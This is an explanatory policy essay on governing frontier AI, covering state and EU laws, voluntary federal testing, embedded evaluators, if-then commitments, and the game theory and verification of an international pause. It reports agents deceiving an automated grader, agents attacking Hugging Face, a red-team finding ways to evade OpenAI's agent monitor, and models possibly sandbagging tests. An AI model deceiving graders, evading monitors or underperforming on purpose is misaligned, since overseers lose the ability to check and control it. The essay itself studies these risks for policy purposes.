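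## Regulation that tightens as evidence grows

Graduated regulation keeps AI development legal by default. Its supporters can argue from how little anyone knows about the size of the danger, without assuming it is small. A government facing this uncertainty can act now on dangers people have already seen, such as agents that break into other companies' computers. It can reduce the uncertainty by making developers disclose their test results and accidents. It can also commit in advance to stronger measures if particular signs appear, so that legislators don't have to start the debate during an emergency.

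Legislators have to decide in advance what to prohibit, and they may choose the wrong thing. The 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. But much of the trouble in July 2026 came from agents communicating during a test, which can happen with models that have already been trained. A duty to report accidents, by contrast, is useful whatever causes them.

Milder rules have also been easier to enact. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement and lets developers choose their own tests, according to a comparison by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

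### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they would reduce the risk and how they protect the model from theft, then follow it, and publish any important change within 30 days
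- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *own* use of their models, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury

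The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, one of the features that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* picks out.

The duty on internal use in the California bill matters because OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The duty to report incidents is so narrow that it might not have covered the July attack, one of the most informative accidents so far. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, but the attack injured nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive an automated grader during a hacking test, but the company could argue that the grader did not exist, or that fooling a grader is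 not the same as evading a control.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

Companies write the frameworks that the law then enforces, so a company that commits to strict safeguards takes on more legal risk than one that promises less or stays vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model so skilled at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement did not apply.

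### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. The amended law drops the ban and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely follows California's law.

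Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this office will share enforcement with the attorney general and may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. A specialist office could learn to recognise a weak risk assessment, which a prosecutor who sees one case a year probably could not. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

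### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less.

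A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its signatories agree to assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

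The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither American law gives officials this power. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

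| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated |
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any size |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
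| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

None of the three laws tightens much by itself, and the compute thresholds may loosen. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. Both American laws would then no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous. The Commission can change the European threshold itself, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

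### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reported. But a president cannot repeal a state statute, so the California and New York laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

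Members of Congress have drafted such an override more than once. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws while creating a federal system. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that goes further. It would override state laws, but it would also legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, known as a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

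A supporter of graduated regulation might accept that exchange, because neither state can block a model. The exchange would be a bad one if Congress removed the state laws first and then failed to agree on the replacement, or if courts interpreted the duty of care so loosely that it required little.

### The unpublished federal framework

For now, federal oversight is voluntary. Trump's Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design a framework with developers. It works in three stages:

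1. Officials run a classified set of tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use the early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

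The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing. On the day of the signing, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework, which the administration did not plan to publish. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described secure storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and a review by officials from several agencies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download. The exemption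 spares small developers, but a developer cannot recall an open model that later turns out to be dangerous.

The administration has kept the document secret since. In September it agreed to release records to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, but by early November it had declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration has a good reason to hide the tests themselves, since they could show a criminal which hacking skills matter most. That doesn't explain why the public may not know which companies take part or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, also objected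 that the secrecy endangers trust and innovation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, no outside expert would catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, check the assessments, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The independence of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, is also in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) revealed in November that the centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

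The framework also does little to address loss of control. Its tests measure hacking, which is only one of the abilities a system would need to escape human control. The 30 days of access come before a release, which may never happen if a company keeps its most capable model for internal research.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Laws that rely on disclosure need someone who can check whether a company's account is true. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

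OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

An earlier exercise shows what such access can achieve. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that they found several ways for an agent to evade the system. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. No outsider could have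 found that gap by testing the finished product. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot end their visit or narrow its scope, whereas AI evaluators work by invitation. But American bank examiners' reports are confidential, while METR can publish what it finds, apart from redactions, which were heavy in its October assessment of Anthropic. A legislature could give AI evaluators a legal right of entry and still let them publish their findings.

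### If-then commitments

For controls to tighten as evidence grows, someone must be required to act on that evidence. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky described commitments of the form "*if* a model can do X, *then* we must have safeguard Y in place". A developer without the safeguard must delay the model or stop work until the safeguard is ready. People who disagree about whether X will ever happen can still agree on what to do if it does, and the commitment places almost no burden on developers if it never does.

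Anthropic carried out one of these commitments in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4:

- The capability was giving significant help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- In one of the tests, two groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One had only the internet, and the other also had the model. Experts gave the first group's plans an average score of 25% and the second group's 63%.
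- The safeguards were filters to block dangerous conversations about such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

Anthropic turned on the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had the capability, though it had not concluded that the model did. Requiring safeguards when a capability can't be ruled out puts the burden of proof on the company. It gives graduated regulation some of the caution that people seek from a ban, but only for models whose capabilities are in doubt.

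A good "if" is harder to write for loss of control. A volunteer in a weapons trial has no reason to fake ignorance, but a misaligned model might underperform on tests to avoid triggering safeguards. Evidence of how models behave in real work can supplement the tests. OpenAI's new rule on pausing an activity after a severe alert is a small if-then commitment of this kind, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem.

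A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. SB 53 would require the company to publish and justify such a change but would not prevent it, so the response promised in an if-then commitment is binding only if it is written into law.

### Requirements that tighten automatically

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors proposed such a law in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, an article in *Science*. They wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones. Strict requirements would begin without a new vote if AI advanced quickly, and would relax if progress slowed.

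The main advantage of automatic triggers is political. Companies can normally block stricter rules by delaying the legislature, but once a trigger is met, the stricter rules take effect unless the legislature acts to stop them. Legislators would also settle the threshold before anyone had invested billions of dollars in a finished product that would cross it. Sceptics have a reason to agree because the rules can also be relaxed, so anyone who expects progress to stall should expect the duties to shrink.

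Someone still has to measure the milestone, and the measurement could be wrong. Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tests. The estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, so the licence requirement could begin about four months too early or too late. That is tolerable if the threshold includes a margin for error. A worse problem is that companies would have a reason to train models to do badly on whichever test the law named, so the regulator would need several tests and the right to change them.

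Bengio and colleagues supported severe rules alongside gradual ones. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, restrict autonomy in important roles and halt development in response to worrying capabilities. Like supporters of licensing, they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show in advance that their plans kept risks acceptably low. Many of them have since backed stricter measures. Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

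Their scheme could therefore start on the third rung of the ladder and reach the fifth. Nothing in force in Europe or the United States does this. The Pacing the Frontier statement asked for tools to slow development if necessary, but a trigger would also need to specify when to use them.

### Defences and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. As the knowledge needed to build a model spreads and the cost falls, they expect such policies to require ever more intrusive surveillance. Licensing would also favour companies rich enough to comply. If most people then depended on two or three models, one flaw or one dishonest owner could affect all of them.

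Their alternative is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot tell marketing from fraud, but an email filter can examine the sender's address and a bank can question the payment. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Some measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, are already in SB 53. Others, such as better public institutions, would be worth having even if AI stopped improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Rishi Bommasani call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

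The incidents of July 2026 offer some support, since Hugging Face staff and the maintainer of an open-source project helped to stop the agents. Britain's latest budget funds this approach, with £500 million for testing advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

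Resilience works best when each harm is small enough to survive, but someone who accepts premise 4 thinks that a single failure could leave society unable to recover. The argument about concentrated power is also stronger against licensing than against a universal halt. A licence gives its holder an advantage over competitors, whereas a universal halt would leave no company with a superintelligence to abuse, although it would give considerable power to whoever enforced it.

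### Standards for agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act would apply the same idea inside computer networks. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it on 9 September 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards that help organisations list every agent on their systems, verify who built and runs each one, watch for agents that exceed their limits, and revoke an agent's access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

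NIST would have a year to write the standards, and most organisations could ignore them, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. But federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. This can affect more than government work, because a company that wants government contracts may find it simpler to follow one standard everywhere. The security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox support the bill, and both could expect to sell more if it passed.

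An inventory would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI knew it had launched the agents. Live monitoring and a quick way to revoke access would have helped, and the planned standards include those too. But a company following the standards voluntarily could still have turned off its monitoring for a test.

A more forceful bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down a model it considered too dangerous. According to Lieu's office, companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records so that investigators could learn from failures. Development would stay legal until an official stepped in, so the bill belongs on the third rung. Axios noted in September that AI bills had made little progress in that Congress.

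### The Manchester Compact

Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement before writing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He read from a letter in which AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far AI-assisted development would go but reported evidence that it was already speeding up progress (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

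Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
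4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third resemble what California already requires and what METR now does at Anthropic, so governments could adopt them quickly. The first is far more demanding, because present methods cannot ensure that a system does what people want. A country that made this a condition of release would have to take today's leading models off the market. If it were only a shared aspiration, it would impose no obligations. The compact's force depends on how close the negotiators come to making the first a condition of release, and on whether a breach has any consequences.

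AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The United States will be hard to persuade. At a G20 gathering in early September, its officials urged other members to take a hands-off approach and avoid rules that could hinder profits, Axios reported. California passed its own law without waiting for an international agreement, and New York copied most of it within six months.

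## Enforcing a halt among rival states

A government can make companies publish safety plans without waiting for other countries to do the same. A halt is harder to impose alone, because a rival that carries on may overtake the country that stops. This is the most common objection to strict controls. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The commentator pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Other critics worry that a halt would work only if governments took on powers that were themselves dangerous.

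### The race as a two-by-two game

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when a halt would serve a country's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. Racing raises a state's chance of finishing first, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, while a winner that paused has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Losing control reduces both states' payoffs by *C*, whichever of them built the system.

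Suppose the states are equally advanced and *C* is 1, so that disaster is as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. The model's formulas then give these expected payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0.50, B: 0.50 | A: 0.06, B: 0.57 |
| A races | A: 0.57, B: 0.06 | A: 0.28, B: 0.28 |

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win. If only A races, its chance of finishing first rises to 82%, and its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that AI companies face, so both race and each gets 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

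The game changes if each government believes that winning could itself be fatal, which makes *C* much larger. These are A's payoffs when disaster is five or ten times as bad as a safe win is good:

| | *C* = 5, B pauses | *C* = 5, B races | *C* = 10, B pauses | *C* = 10, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| A races | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 5, A should pause if B pauses and race if B races, so the contest has become an assurance game. When *C* is 10, A should pause even if B races, because a second reckless competitor would make disaster more likely for both. For equal states, the contest becomes an assurance game when *C* reaches about 1.6, and once *C* reaches about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races.

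For both states to pause, several things must be true:

- Both governments must think losing control is much worse than losing to each other. A leader who would rather risk extinction than live under a rival's dominance has a low *C* and will race.
- They must expect a pause to make AI safer. The model assumes that pausing removes the danger completely, which is generous.
- Neither state can be too far ahead. If the leader would win an even contest 90% of the time and *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause and the follower to race, since overtaking a careful leader is the follower's best hope.

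A pause is also easier to agree on when winning brings less advantage over losing. If the loser still enjoyed 30% of the winner's benefits, equal states could agree to pause once *C* reached 0.8 instead of 1.6.

In practice, governments act on how dangerous they *believe* the technology is, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger is growing. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024: open letters, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper shows that self-interest *could* lead states to a moratorium, but it does not measure *C* for Washington or Beijing. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states to the game would leave less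 room for a pause.

### What a country risks by pausing alone

China may not be racing at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has even allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a government determined to win a race. Wu's roadmap is evidence that China is racing, although it came from a company. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could start one, and that a rival might then win, the contest might lead to war, or the winner might lose control of its own system.

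Some people see the danger of losing control as a reason to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished, that an American government might not use its lead for safety, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home.

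The economist Li Gan has estimated how much time a lead would buy. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. With research speeds held constant, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is

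(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the speed of progress from copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research. A follower that makes four-fifths of its progress by copying has a *u* of about 4, which roughly doubles the time.

A country with a lead like this could therefore pause for most of a year without losing it. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause spent on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. But this assumes the country that finishes first can end the danger from its rival's system. Without that assumption, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% in a race to 94%. The underlying risk figures are illustrative, so the size of the drop matters less than how much it depends on what the other country does. For a pause longer than a year, the objection about being overtaken is sound, and both countries would have to stop.

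The United States and China might at least discuss a halt. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks the two countries could manage without trust if they agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes.

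### Checking compliance, step by step

1. **Count the chips.** A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors can start from sales records. They can then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that such visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Chips that securely report their own location would need fewer visits, but governments would have to get manufacturers to build this into new models. Smuggled chips have no reliable records, and states may refuse to open military sites.

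2. **Inspect the data centres.** The parties would move large clusters of chips into sites that they had declared to one another. Satellite images and power supplies can help to reveal undeclared ones. These methods already exist, and what is missing is an agreement that gives inspectors access.

3. **Confirm what the chips are doing.** A data centre that answers customers' questions can use the same chips to train a new model. Inspectors must be able to tell the difference without seeing trade secrets or private conversations. The methods for this are still in development.

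One approach to the third step is to audit companies' own records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose and chip time of every job. They judge that basic auditing could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips needs such reports, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

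Another approach relies on hardware that records data moving between machines, so that inspectors can rerun samples of the work and check that the results match. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot on a single rack of chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches a full system that would protect users' privacy, but the design has not yet reached laboratory testing. A version used to enforce a treaty would have to withstand a government determined to cheat.

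Without such tools, an early halt would be much more disruptive. The blogger David (in Somerville) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. People would then lose access to much of the AI they already use, although most proposals for a halt promise to preserve that access. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It describes workable ways to check agreements and argues that research now would reduce both the cost and the security concerns later.

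### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Even with good inspections, an agreement might not last long. In Gan's main example, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later a country begins to cheat, the more chips it has and the faster it can close the gap.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival does respond in time, both race and get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance that the rival responds in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

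As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find evidence sooner to keep that chance at 32%, and faster detection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. The right-hand column shows what the agreement is worth to each country after it pays for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Value of the agreement (a race is worth 1.00) |
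|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. This happens at month 18.9, even though nobody has cheated and the gap between the models has not changed. Before then, monitoring makes cheating a bad choice on average, but a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it.

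### What this means for Plan A

The best-known proposal for a long pause is "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project presents its scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

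If Gan's date applied to Plan A, the agreement would stop being worthwhile in 2036, with more than three years of the pause left. That is not a forecast. Gan's example covers a 36-month pause, and its payoffs and monitoring costs are invented. The date moves a long way when they change:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains worthwhile until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, neither country would sign in the first place.
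- If both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the date moves back to month 25.5.
- If a country needs a month to respond after it detects cheating, the date moves forward to month 14.8.

The result also depends on what counts as winning. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first once it resumes. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack.

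A five-year pause would therefore need more than a promise and a fixed inspection budget. The parties could hold regular reviews and require faster detection over time. They could also stop installing new chips, since growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time in Gan's model. That would be a much larger sacrifice, because it would limit the use of existing AI as well as the training of new models.

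Another feature of Plan A could shorten the pause. The plan makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no company or country can gain a monopoly. This would also make the rivals more evenly matched. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states find it easier to agree to a pause, but in Gan's model they find it harder to keep one. In Gan's model, if two equal countries pause and a country that cheats needs a 12-month lead to win, the agreement is worthwhile only until month 12.4, and if a six-month lead is enough, the agreement is never worthwhile.

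The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed. This threat may be more believable than a threat to restart the race. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the danger, the leader initially prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, because racing is so likely to kill everyone. But destroying a rival's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

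### How governments could lose the option

Governments that wait for clearer evidence may lose the ability to impose a halt. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI examines how this could happen. Chips could spread to too many places to track, or developers might learn to train a dangerous model across many small clusters or with much less computing power. Voters and armies might come to depend on AI, and a war between the United States and China would end any talks.

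A halt would be hardest to enforce once someone had created a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. A government could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival. Inspectors would then have to monitor the *use* of AI indefinitely, on far more machines.

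Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help build a more harmful successor, and some of the models that companies now use for AI research may already be close to meeting this definition. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and so recommends acting early. Barnett proposes tracking chips, funding research on verification, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, and sharing information with China, all of which fall well short of a halt. These steps would also be useful under graduated regulation, and they would cost much less than a halt that turned out to be unnecessary.

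### How an agreement would end

States are more likely to join an agreement if they know how it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke examined eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out how to tell when its purpose had been achieved. The treaties mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

Any test for ending an AI agreement involves a compromise. A fixed date is easy to verify but would arrive whether or not AI was safe. An expert panel could assess safety, but governments might not accept its decision. A rule that lifted the limits after a period without accidents would give opponents of AI a reason to cause one.

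Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, and members should have time to react if a country outside the agreement starts to build one.

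Any one country could end the halt under Finke's plan by refusing to extend it, while MIRI's draft would keep the halt in force until every country agreed to change it. Finke's plan would be easier to sign, but companies could stockpile chips and ideas for the date the limits ended, which might make the race that followed more dangerous.

### Nuclear arms, germ weapons and gene splicing

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can accept inspections. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. Finke considers it perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START worked because missiles were large and countable, governments owned them all, and both sides feared nuclear war. In 1972, the two countries had also agreed to limit missile defences, a technology they had not yet perfected. That treaty lasted 30 years,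 until the United States decided that it needed such defences against other enemies and withdrew. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, before the treaty expired.

AI chips can also be counted, but private companies own most of them and use them for ordinary business. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance when each side had thousands of warheads, but one hidden training run might be enough to build superintelligence. Inspectors of AI would therefore have to be far more thorough.

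The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and has 189 members, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators doubted that inspections would work, because the Soviet Union had long resisted them on its territory and equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

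AI poses the same problem, because its equipment has both peaceful and dangerous uses. For now, though, a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it harder to hide than a germ laboratory. Better training methods will gradually make it easier to hide.

Gene splicing is the most encouraging precedent. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists worldwide complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. It later relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the early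 fears had been exaggerated.

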